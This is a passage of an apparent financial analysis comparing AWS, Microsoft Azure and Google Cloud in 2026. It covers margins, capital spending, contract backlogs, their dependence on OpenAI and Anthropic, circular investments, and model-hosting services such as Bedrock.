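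Microsoft doesn't publish an operating margin for Azure. The nearest substitute was the margin of its former Intelligent Cloud segment, which was 41% in April to June 2026 but also covered software for customers' own servers. Microsoft stopped reporting separate costs and margins for its former segments when it reorganized, according to Techzine. This made Azure's profit harder to estimate, although the reorganization made its revenue easier to see. The new Agents and Infra segment had a margin of 53% in the third quarter, but it includes the highly profitable Office business.

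Microsoft still publishes a gross margin for Microsoft Cloud, which fell from 68% to 66% in the year to the third quarter. Hood attributed the decline to Azure's growing share of sales. Gross margin deducts only the direct cost of providing a service, not research, sales or administration, so it isn't comparable with AWS's 38.7%.

Margins also look better than usual while companies are building quickly, because they record a server's cost gradually over the years they expect to use it. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $54.2 billion on property and equipment, 68% more than a year earlier, but its depreciation and similar costs rose only 31%, to $20.0 billion. Much of the cost of the new data centers will therefore reduce profits in later years, and AWS will need continued revenue growth to keep its margin.

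### Capital spending and free cash flow

Free cash flow shows the effect of the spending sooner. It is the cash a business generates from operations minus what it pays for property and equipment. All three companies publish it for the whole company but not separately for the cloud business.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | $75.9 billion | $45.2 billion | $51.4 billion |
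| Expected capital spending for 2026 | About $220 billion | About $170 billion | About $200 billion |
| Latest free cash flow | −$42.4 billion over twelve months | $18.6 billion in the quarter | −$9.1 billion in the quarter |

The spending figures need adjusting before they can be compared. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes $7.4 billion of finance leases, which are long-term rentals that it counts in full when they begin. It paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment, about half of what Amazon spent. Amazon's total covers robots and satellites as well as data centers, although most of it goes to AWS, according to 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). Alphabet's spending also supports Search, YouTube and the development of Gemini.

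Amazon raised its planned spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion in July because memory and other components had become more expensive, CRN reported. The extra $20 billion may therefore buy few or no additional servers.

Amazon spent about $172 billion of its planned $220 billion in the first three quarters. That leaves about $48 billion for the fourth, more than a third less than it spent in the third. Either many large payments fell due in the summer, or Amazon will exceed its plan for the year.

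Amazon's trailing twelve-month free cash flow fell from $1.2 billion in March to −$7.6 billion in June and −$42.4 billion in September. D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon's shares dropped 7% in after-hours trading on the October results, as investors worried about how much cash it was using. Jassy told analysts that Amazon could afford the spending and that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

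Alphabet's free cash flow was also negative, at −$5.9 billion in the second quarter and −$9.1 billion in the third. In June, the company announced it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares to help pay for AI infrastructure, according to Gerut. Microsoft's free cash flow stayed positive, helped by its office software business and by leasing some capacity instead of buying it. Subtracting the full $7.4 billion of new finance leases would still leave about $11 billion for the quarter.

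Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, which will give AWS more of the capacity that Jassy says it lacks. Google, the rival that gained the most on AWS in 2026, will also expand, as Alphabet plans to raise its spending by half, to $300 billion.

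## Signed contracts and the weight of OpenAI and Anthropic

AWS takes in more revenue than Azure or Google Cloud, but its backlog was smaller than Microsoft's or Google's in the first half of 2026.

| End of quarter | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $364 billion | $462 billion | $627 billion |
| June 2026 | $496 billion | $514 billion | $678 billion |

AWS's backlog had grown to about $578 billion by the end of September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Microsoft reported $677 billion, up 73% in a year but almost unchanged since June. Microsoft's lead over AWS shrank from $263 billion to about $99 billion in six months.

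The venture investor Tunguz attributes AWS's low rank in June to timing. Microsoft secured a large commitment from OpenAI early, while Amazon's big contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic came later. The dates support this explanation, since Amazon and Anthropic signed their ten-year contract, worth at least $110 billion, in April 2026, too late to count in AWS's March backlog. The backlog then rose by $132 billion between March and June. If Amazon added the full $110 billion at once, Anthropic accounted for five sixths of the increase.

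### Scope and contract length

Microsoft's backlog covers all its contracts with businesses, so a company that signs up for three years of Office adds to it. Amazon's covers long-term contracts, mostly for AWS. Google Cloud's is mainly contracts for computing and data services, but since March it has also included orders for TPUs that customers will install in their own data centers.

Google Cloud's backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, from $240 billion to $462 billion. On Alphabet's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi attributed the increase to strong demand for enterprise AI and the inclusion of TPU sales, but didn't say how much each added. She expected the vast majority of the TPU revenue to arrive in 2027.

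The backlogs also turn into revenue at different speeds. Ashkenazi expected just over half of the $462 billion to become revenue within 24 months. That averages more than $115 billion a year, well above Google Cloud's run rate of $80 billion at the time. AWS's contracts had an average of 5.5 years left in March, according to Tunguz. If every contract had 5.5 years left and customers spent evenly, AWS would earn about $66 billion a year from its $364 billion, less than half its run rate. This estimate is rough because spending under AI contracts tends to rise as new data centers open. Still, the gap suggests that Google had more revenue under contract for 2026 and 2027 than AWS did.

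None of this puts a ceiling on revenue. Pichai said in April that Google Cloud's customers had outpaced their initial commitments by 45%.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) shows the minimum the company owes each cloud. Sean took these minimums from the version filed on November 2 and calculated the yearly averages by spreading each minimum evenly over its term.

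| Cloud | Minimum spending | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can't cancel the Amazon contract unless Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. Microsoft's position is weaker because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Some of the GPUs Microsoft rents were already behind schedule in October.

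The Amazon contract gives Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, using Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips, according to the investment firm Inter Capital. Anthropic also has a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for 5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, according to an Anthropic announcement carried by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Inter Capital puts the TPU deal at about 3.5 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031.

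In the same announcement, Anthropic called AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner". But Anthropic's minimum spending with Google is higher than with AWS, and Google will receive the money sooner. Anthropic also expects to use another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, which it left out of its table of obligations. If Google's backlog also excludes that capacity, the $514 billion reported for June greatly understates Google's expected business with Anthropic.

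The three clouds together account for only 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. Another $120.5 billion could go to SpaceX, which rents Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic has also begun leasing data centers that its partners will run for it, under a plan called Anthropic Direct, and the rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. It expects the plan to make up a growing share of its investment in computing. AWS's contract therefore guarantees it a minimum amount of business, but not a constant share of Anthropic's spending.

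Almost all of this is new. Anthropic had $54.6 billion in non-cancelable commitments for hosting and computing at the end of 2025, according to 龙.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's largest known commitment to these three clouds is to Microsoft. OpenAI plans to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). That is more than twice Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon.

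OpenAI has also agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity at AWS, starting in 2027 (24/7 Wall St.'s *$960 Billion* (2026)). Anthropic's 5 gigawatts could bring the two labs' total to up to 7 gigawatts, nearly twice the power AWS added for all its customers in 2025.

### OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog

Microsoft doesn't publish OpenAI's share of its backlog, but two growth rates imply a minimum. Tunguz reports Hood as saying that the backlog grew 84% in the year to June 2026, or 25% without OpenAI.

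The first growth rate gives the backlog a year earlier:

$678 billion ÷ 1.84 = about $368 billion

Suppose that none of this came from OpenAI. The rest of the backlog then grew by 25%:

$368 billion × 1.25 = about $461 billion

OpenAI's share in June 2026 is what remains:

$678 billion − $461 billion = about $217 billion, or 32%

If OpenAI already had contracts in the backlog in June 2025, its share a year later was higher. Each $10 billion of earlier contracts raises OpenAI's later amount by $12.5 billion, because that $10 billion no longer counts toward the part of the backlog that grew by 25%. With $20 billion of earlier contracts, OpenAI would account for about $242 billion, or 36% of the backlog. OpenAI's planned purchases of $250 billion suggest a similar figure, since it had used only a small part of them by June.

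Anthropic's contract with Microsoft, signed in November 2025, adds to the concentration. If all $44.9 billion of it was in the June backlog, the two labs made up at least 39% of the total, and growth without either of them was about 13%, compared with the 25% that Hood reported.

AWS depends less on any one contract. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment is 19% of AWS's $578 billion September backlog, and OpenAI's Trainium contract makes the two labs' combined share higher. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google equals 24% of Google Cloud's June backlog, but that backlog may not include the full amount, because the companies amended the contract as late as October.

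Microsoft's backlog in June was at most $461 billion excluding OpenAI but including Anthropic and Office contracts. AWS's backlog was about $386 billion excluding Anthropic. Much of Microsoft's lead in signed contracts therefore comes from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the fiscal year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). At the end of June, OpenAI still owed $6.0 billion of that, about a quarter. In the following quarter, revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion, or 11% of Microsoft's total. That was more than Microsoft earned from any one of these businesses: Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows licenses and Surface devices (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

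These amounts combine what OpenAI pays for Azure computing with the share of its own revenue that it pays Microsoft. A dollar of revenue sharing brings Microsoft far more profit, because it costs almost nothing to provide while computing is expensive. Microsoft didn't disclose how the $24.1 billion divides between the two. If $4 billion of it was revenue sharing, for example, OpenAI bought about $20 billion of services.

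Several news outlets compare the $24.1 billion with Microsoft's AI run rate of $37 billion. 界面's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (2026) is one of them, and its headline says Microsoft's AI revenue comes mainly from OpenAI. The first figure is 65% of the second, but it is a full year's total, not a run rate, so the percentage understates OpenAI's share when revenue is rising.

A better method is to estimate what OpenAI paid in January to March 2026 alone. Revenue from OpenAI totaled $24.1 billion over four quarters and was $10 billion in the fifth. If it grew at a steady rate, that rate was about 24% a quarter.

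| Calendar quarter | Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $4.2 billion (estimated) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $5.3 billion (estimated) |
| First quarter of 2026 | $6.5 billion (estimated) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $8.1 billion (estimated) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion (reported) |

The $6.5 billion estimate for the first quarter of 2026 is about 70% of Microsoft's $9.25 billion in AI revenue for that quarter. Corden (2026) reports the same share in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

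But Microsoft's AI run rate may leave out some of OpenAI's payments, such as the revenue sharing, in which case OpenAI's share is below 70%. If the run rate includes all of them, Microsoft's other AI revenue was only about $11 billion a year in early 2026. Copilot for office workers would have accounted for $5 billion to $7 billion of that, leaving $4 billion to $6 billion for GitHub Copilot, Foundry and every other AI customer on Azure, which seems low for a company with so many business customers.

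OpenAI has a similar weight in Azure's growth. By the estimates in the table, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI rose by $5.8 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while Azure's revenue rose by $10.8 billion. If all of OpenAI's payments count as Azure revenue, OpenAI supplied a little over half of the increase, close to Stifel's estimate for the fiscal year to June.

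### What Anthropic pays AWS

Amazon has disclosed no comparable figure for Anthropic. Jassy said in July that AI labs were using "gobs and gobs of compute", but he didn't say how much of AWS's AI revenue came from them.

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, and AWS earned about $6.25 billion from AI in the same quarter. Even if Anthropic had bought all its computing from AWS, it would have accounted for at most about 90% of AWS's AI revenue.

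The actual share was much lower, because Anthropic had other suppliers. One was SpaceX, whose contract began in May at $1.25 billion a month, according to Inter Capital. If Anthropic paid the full price for May and June, SpaceX received $2.5 billion, which leaves $3.1 billion for AWS, Google and everyone else. In that case, Anthropic accounted for at most 50% of AWS's AI revenue, or 25% if AWS received half of the $3.1 billion.

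Anthropic's contract minimum leads to a similar estimate. It averages $11 billion a year, or $2.75 billion a quarter, which is equal to 44% of AWS's AI revenue in the second quarter. But Anthropic may owe less in the early years, before most of the capacity exists, and it can spend more than the minimum.

Both methods could understate the share if SpaceX charged a reduced price at first. More of Anthropic's spending could then have gone to AWS, and the share could exceed 50%. Both methods also leave out the fee that AWS earns when its customers buy Claude through Bedrock.

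Amazon's $15 billion run rate is for the first quarter, before the new contract began. Anthropic's computing costs rose by 77% between the second quarter and the third. If they rose at the same rate between the first quarter and the second, Anthropic spent about $3.2 billion on computing in the first quarter. It would account for 25% to 50% of AWS's AI revenue if 30% to 60% of that spending went to AWS, which is a reasonable share for a company's primary cloud provider.

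| Run rate, first quarter of 2026 | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue as announced | Over $37 billion | Over $15 billion |
| Largest lab's payments (estimated) | About $26 billion | $4 billion to $7.5 billion |
| Other AI revenue | About $11 billion | $7.5 billion to $11 billion |

Without OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft's AI revenue was therefore somewhere between equal to AWS's and about one and a half times as large. That is a much smaller lead than the announced figures suggest, and part of it comes from Copilot. The estimate for Microsoft is less certain than the one for AWS. If Microsoft's AI run rate excludes $5 billion of OpenAI's yearly payments, its other AI revenue rises to $16 billion, about 1.5 to 2 times AWS's.

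The labs also matter for the clouds' recent growth. Anthropic's computing costs rose by about $4.3 billion from the second quarter to the third, to $9.9 billion. AWS and Google Cloud together added $9.7 billion of revenue over the same period. Some of Anthropic's extra spending went to SpaceX, but if even $3 billion of it went to AWS and Google Cloud, that would be almost a third of their combined increase.

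### Investments that return as revenue

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic buys computing from all three. Forlini calls these relationships "circular". Some of what a lab spends may be the clouds' own money coming back to them rather than a sign of real demand.

Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it renting the company's servers. The cloud division records $5 billion of revenue, while the company lists its new shares in the lab as an asset and records no expense for the investment. The company reports higher sales and probably higher profit, although no money has come in from outside.

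Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). It bought $8 billion of convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) between 2023 and 2025, and $10 billion of stock in the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon gave Anthropic more cash than Anthropic spent on computing from all its suppliers.

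Inter Capital says Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS in return for Amazon's commitment to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, most of it tied to milestones. Amazon still had $15 billion of that left to invest after June.

Amazon has also gained from the arrangement because its stake in Anthropic has risen in value. The stake was worth about $74 billion on paper in an April filing (Fortune, 2026), based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic. Investors later valued the company at $965 billion. These gains increase Amazon's net income but not AWS's revenue or operating profit. They were also hard to measure before the IPO. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Amazon's and Anthropic's filings and found that their values for the same convertible notes differed by $15.7 billion.

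The main reply to the concern is that Anthropic earns enough from its own customers to pay for its computing. It took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, about twice its computing costs, and $17.0 billion in the third. Usage fees from businesses made up about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Amazon's $18 billion and the remaining $15 billion would also cover only 30% of the contract's $110 billion minimum, and Anthropic can spend that money on other things, such as salaries or Google's chips.

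Amazon also cannot order Anthropic to buy from AWS. Anthropic's November filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock after the IPO and Google 13.7%, but these shares generally carry no votes (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026)).

This reply is convincing for AWS's current revenue from Anthropic, except that the clouds are also Anthropic's customers, as Forlini points out, so some of Anthropic's revenue comes from the companies it pays. If Amazon pays for its engineers to use Claude and Anthropic spends that money on Trainium servers, the money has again returned to Amazon. The size of these purchases is unknown.

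The reply is weaker for Microsoft and OpenAI. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports, based on audited documents Zitron saw, that OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025. That is more than the $34 billion it spent, so the loss must include charges unrelated to running the business. But with losses that large, OpenAI probably relied on investors for part of what it paid Microsoft.

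### Whether the labs can keep paying

Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers a total of $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, before any money from the IPO, so it could meet the next year's payments even if its growth stopped.

Later years are less secure, because Anthropic's customers have promised to spend far less than Anthropic has. At the end of June, they were under contract for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn, and many could cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Two customers, which the draft prospectus didn't name, reportedly each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Anthropic has offered businesses cheaper tokens to encourage them to sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

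Anthropic's costs have also begun to rise faster than its sales. Computing and infrastructure took 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third. Some of that increase pays for training models that the company will sell later, so it isn't necessarily a bad sign. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth to slow.

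If a lab stopped paying, the damage to AWS would depend on when. Jassy said in July that AWS earns back the cost of servers and networking equipment in a little under three years, and that its contracts for AI capacity last at least five, according to Tunguz. AWS would therefore already have recovered the cost of the servers if a lab failed in the fourth year. If the lab failed in the first year, AWS would have to rent the new machines to someone else, which would be easy during a shortage like that of 2026 but much harder if the lab had failed because demand for AI fell.

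## How much customers use each cloud's model hosting

AI labs rent computers from cloud providers, which also sell access to the labs' models. A bank that wants to use Claude can buy access directly from Anthropic or through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft.

Suppose the bank uses Claude through a cloud company to summarize loan applications. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens the customer sends and $10 per million tokens the model writes, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. If an application has 3,000 tokens and its summary has 500, the bank pays 1.1 cents, or $11,000 for a million applications. At the 2025 fee of about 16 cents per dollar, the cloud company keeps roughly $1,800 of that and passes the rest to Anthropic.

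### Bedrock's growth

Amazon (2026) reported that customer spending on Bedrock grew 170% in the first quarter. Customers spent more in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined. By July, Amazon said, Bedrock had hundreds of thousands of customers.

Neither spending figure is in dollars, but together they imply a minimum growth rate for the second quarter of 2026. For every $100 that customers spent on Bedrock in the fourth quarter of 2025, they spent $270 in the first quarter of 2026. Second-quarter spending exceeded the total for all earlier quarters, so it was more than $370, or at least 37% above the first quarter. The true growth rate was higher because that total also includes spending before October 2025. If that earlier spending came to $150 on the same scale, second-quarter spending grew by more than 90%.

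Anthropic grew in much the same way. Its revenue rose 132%, from about $2.0 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion was also more than all its earlier revenue combined, which was about $9.7 billion based on the yearly figures in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Much of Bedrock's growth may therefore reflect demand for Claude, which customers could also buy elsewhere. However, Bedrock grew faster than Anthropic in the first quarter, possibly because more Claude customers were choosing AWS or because they were also buying other models there.

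Amazon reported that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock in the third quarter as a year earlier. Anthropic's total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period. The comparison is a little unfair to Bedrock, because large companies tend to adopt new technology slowly and Amazon didn't disclose how much spending by all customers grew.

In October, Jassy called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history, according to Millward. That is the closest he has come to giving its size, but "multibillion-dollar" could mean $3 billion a year or $15 billion.

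### Foundry and Google's platform

Microsoft Foundry's revenue more than tripled in the year to September 2026. That is slower than the growth in Fortune 500 spending on Bedrock, but Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models to businesses well before AWS could, so Foundry probably started the year from a higher level.

Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said in April that customers were processing more than 16 billion tokens per minute through direct use of Google's own models, up about 60% from 10 billion a quarter earlier. Bedrock's token volume grew nearly 17-fold in the year to the third quarter, which means it roughly doubled each quarter on average. That is faster than Google's platform grew in early 2026, though the periods differ and Amazon hasn't said how many tokens Bedrock started from.

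Pichai also said that 330 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past twelve months, and 35 of them more than ten trillion. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $1 million, which is an ordinary software bill for a large company.

### Why token counts don't compare

Sixteen billion tokens per minute is about 2.1 quadrillion over a 90-day quarter. Google's revenue from them depends on the average price per token, which Google doesn't publish.

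| Average price per million tokens | Revenue in a quarter |
|---|---|
| $0.25 | $0.5 billion |
| $1 | $2.1 billion |
| $2 | $4.1 billion |

All of these prices are plausible for a mix of large and small models, so the token count does little to narrow the earlier estimate that products built on Google's models brought in $9 billion to $21 billion a year.

Prices vary widely even among one company's models. Claude Fable 5.1 costs five times as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, so the bank's million summaries would cost $55,000 instead of $11,000 for the same number of tokens. Customers also pay less when they send the same text repeatedly or can wait for an answer.

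OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, ranks models by token volume. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ninth. Sacra cites the ranking as a sign of OpenAI's price cuts, but notes OpenRouter's warning that token volume doesn't directly measure spending.

Bedrock's customers also seem to have been paying less per token. If spending by all its customers had grown sevenfold, as it did among the Fortune 500, while tokens grew 17-fold, the average price per token would have fallen by almost 60%. Price cuts probably explain part of that. Anthropic estimated that its own cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

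Google's count includes only its own models, so it excludes customers' use of Claude on Google Cloud, while Bedrock's total covers models from many companies. Google's count also leaves out the tokens its models process for Search or the Gemini app. A company that included its own products could report a far higher number without selling more to cloud customers.

### Which models each cloud offers

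Until 2026, Azure alone among the three clouds sold OpenAI's leading models, because Microsoft held exclusive rights to them. In April, Amazon announced that GPT-5.4 was available on Bedrock to a limited group of customers and that GPT-5.5 would follow. By July, Bedrock offered GPT-5.6 as a regular service, and by October it had several versions of GPT-6. Amazon also added a service for building AI agents with OpenAI's technology.

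Before this change, a company with its data on AWS had to send requests to another supplier to use OpenAI's models. It can now use them under the same contract and security controls as the rest of its software. Microsoft therefore has more competition for these customers, but it may keep more of each sale because it reportedly no longer owes OpenAI a share.

OpenAI's limited preview on Bedrock began only at the end of April, so it can't explain Bedrock's 170% growth in the first quarter. It could have contributed to growth in the second and third quarters.

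Claude is available on all three clouds, so none of them can attract customers by being the only one to offer it. Google sells Claude alongside its own competing model, Gemini. Amazon's lists of new Bedrock models include Gemma, which Google lets anyone download, but not Gemini. Bedrock also offers Grok from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and two models from Chinese labs, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3.

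AWS now offers most of the leading American models, with Gemini the main exception. Its selection is much stronger than at the start of 2026, but Azure already sold most of the models AWS added.

### Who records the sale

Anthropic books cloud sales gross, while OpenAI has booked only its own share because it treats Microsoft as the main seller on Azure, as Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, explains. The labs' methods suggest how the clouds probably record the same sales:

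| Customer spends $100 on | Lab records | Cloud probably records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude through Bedrock | $100 | About $16 |
| OpenAI's models through Azure | About $20 or less | $100 |

This is an inference, and the clouds may see their own role differently. If it is right, Microsoft's AI revenue looks larger relative to AWS's than it would in a comparison of what their customers spend.

In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023, according to 龙. The share for 2026 isn't known, but it probably remained high. If deducting the clouds' fees would lower Anthropic's reported revenue by 6% to 10%, as Axios reported, a 16% fee implies that between 37% and 62% of its revenue came through clouds.

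If the share was still 47% in the second quarter of 2026, customers spent $5.4 billion on Claude through Amazon and Google. If AWS handled half of that, or $2.7 billion, it would have recorded about $0.4 billion as fees, and counting the rest would have raised its AI run rate from $25 billion to about $34 billion. The run rate would have been $31 billion if AWS handled a third of the spending, and $37 billion if it handled two thirds.

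These figures may overstate the effect, because AWS probably earns more than the fee. At 16 cents per dollar, the fee is unlikely to cover the cost of the accelerators that run Claude. Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the second quarter, including training. If Anthropic pays AWS for the computing behind Bedrock, AWS already counts that money as revenue from renting out hardware. Microsoft's 80 cents may have to cover the computing as well, so the two arrangements differ in more than how the companies record revenue.

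According to 龙, OpenAI told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. The fees were only about $351 million in 2025, but Anthropic's run rate had reached $47 billion by late May 2026. At the same fee rate and share of cloud sales, the fees would come to about $3.6 billion a year. OpenAI's claim was therefore reasonable for the run rate but not for 2025 revenue. Anthropic replied that it was following established accounting rules.

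### What OpenAI's restated revenue implies

OpenAI later used the same method itself, for the figure of nearly $70 billion that Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September. The $20 billion difference from OpenAI's usual figure is useful because it is the part of partner sales that the company normally leaves out. If OpenAI normally records 20% of these sales, the missing part is 80%:

80% of partner sales = $20 billion

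partner sales = $25 billion a year

If OpenAI no longer records any revenue from partner sales, those sales were $20 billion a year. Most were probably on Azure, which had sold OpenAI's models for years, but some may have been on Bedrock.

Spending on Claude can be estimated in a similar way. Anthropic's run rate in the third quarter was $68 billion. If 47% of it came through Amazon and Google, customers were spending about $32 billion a year on Claude through those two clouds. If AWS accounted for half of that, its share would be $16 billion. Bedrock also sells other models, so its customers may have been spending nearly as much as Foundry's by the autumn of 2026. Both estimates are rough, because AWS's share of Claude sales could easily be a third instead of a half, and OpenAI's restated figure was an unaudited adjustment for investors.

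OpenAI's partner sales also seem high compared with Microsoft's AI run rate. If that run rate included everything OpenAI paid Microsoft, only $4 billion to $6 billion a year was left in early 2026 for Foundry, GitHub Copilot and Azure's other AI customers. Even if Foundry had accounted for all $6 billion, its sales would have had to more than triple in about six months to reach $20 billion, whereas they more than tripled over a full year. Microsoft's AI run rate therefore probably excluded some of OpenAI's payments, which would mean its AI business outside OpenAI was larger than the earlier estimate of $11 billion.

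### Jassy's forecast for Bedrock

Jassy thinks Bedrock could match EC2, one of AWS's oldest and largest services. He made the forecast in October 2025, when he said Amazon was building Bedrock to be "the biggest inference engine in the world", according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*. He described it as a long-term possibility without giving a date, and repeated the forecast a year later.

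His main argument is that customers will use several models. He expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two or three years, with some better at coding or images and others faster or cheaper. He also expects many customers to use more than one in the same application. These customers would want a single service that offers all the models and lets them switch without rebuilding their security controls.

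Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out, according to Sacra. Spellbook, which makes contract review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began offering a competing legal product. Amazon has a cost advantage because Bedrock runs mostly on Trainium. Converge Digest reports that Amazon expects its operating margin on inference to be several percentage points higher with its own chips than with outside suppliers' chips.

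Jassy's historical example is less convincing. He pointed out that people once expected Google's TensorFlow to be the dominant software for building AI models, but that PyTorch is now much bigger. This shows that an early leader can lose its position, but developers largely moved from one leading product to another rather than using six or eight at once.

Customers can also use several models without Bedrock by buying from each lab directly. More than half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside Amazon's and Google's clouds. Labs have good reasons to encourage direct sales, which save them the cloud provider's fee. Anthropic's draft prospectus also listed as a risk that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms.

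It would also be hard for Bedrock to match EC2's revenue because AWS keeps perhaps only 16% of what customers spend on Claude through Bedrock, but everything they pay for EC2. Amazon doesn't publish EC2's revenue, but if it were $50 billion a year and Bedrock earned only a 16% fee on sales, customers would have to spend more than $310 billion a year on Bedrock to match it. That is about twice the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026, even with OpenAI's partner sales counted in full. The required spending would be lower if Bedrock's revenue included payments from labs for computing, or if customers moved to models on which AWS keeps more of the price.

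Models that anyone can download could help with that, because AWS can host them without sending most of the money to a lab. But other companies can host them too. Fireworks, an American hosting company, offers Kimi K3, and the coding company Cursor built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi. A customer with enough engineers can also run such a model on servers rented from AWS, and the revenue then goes to EC2 instead of Bedrock.
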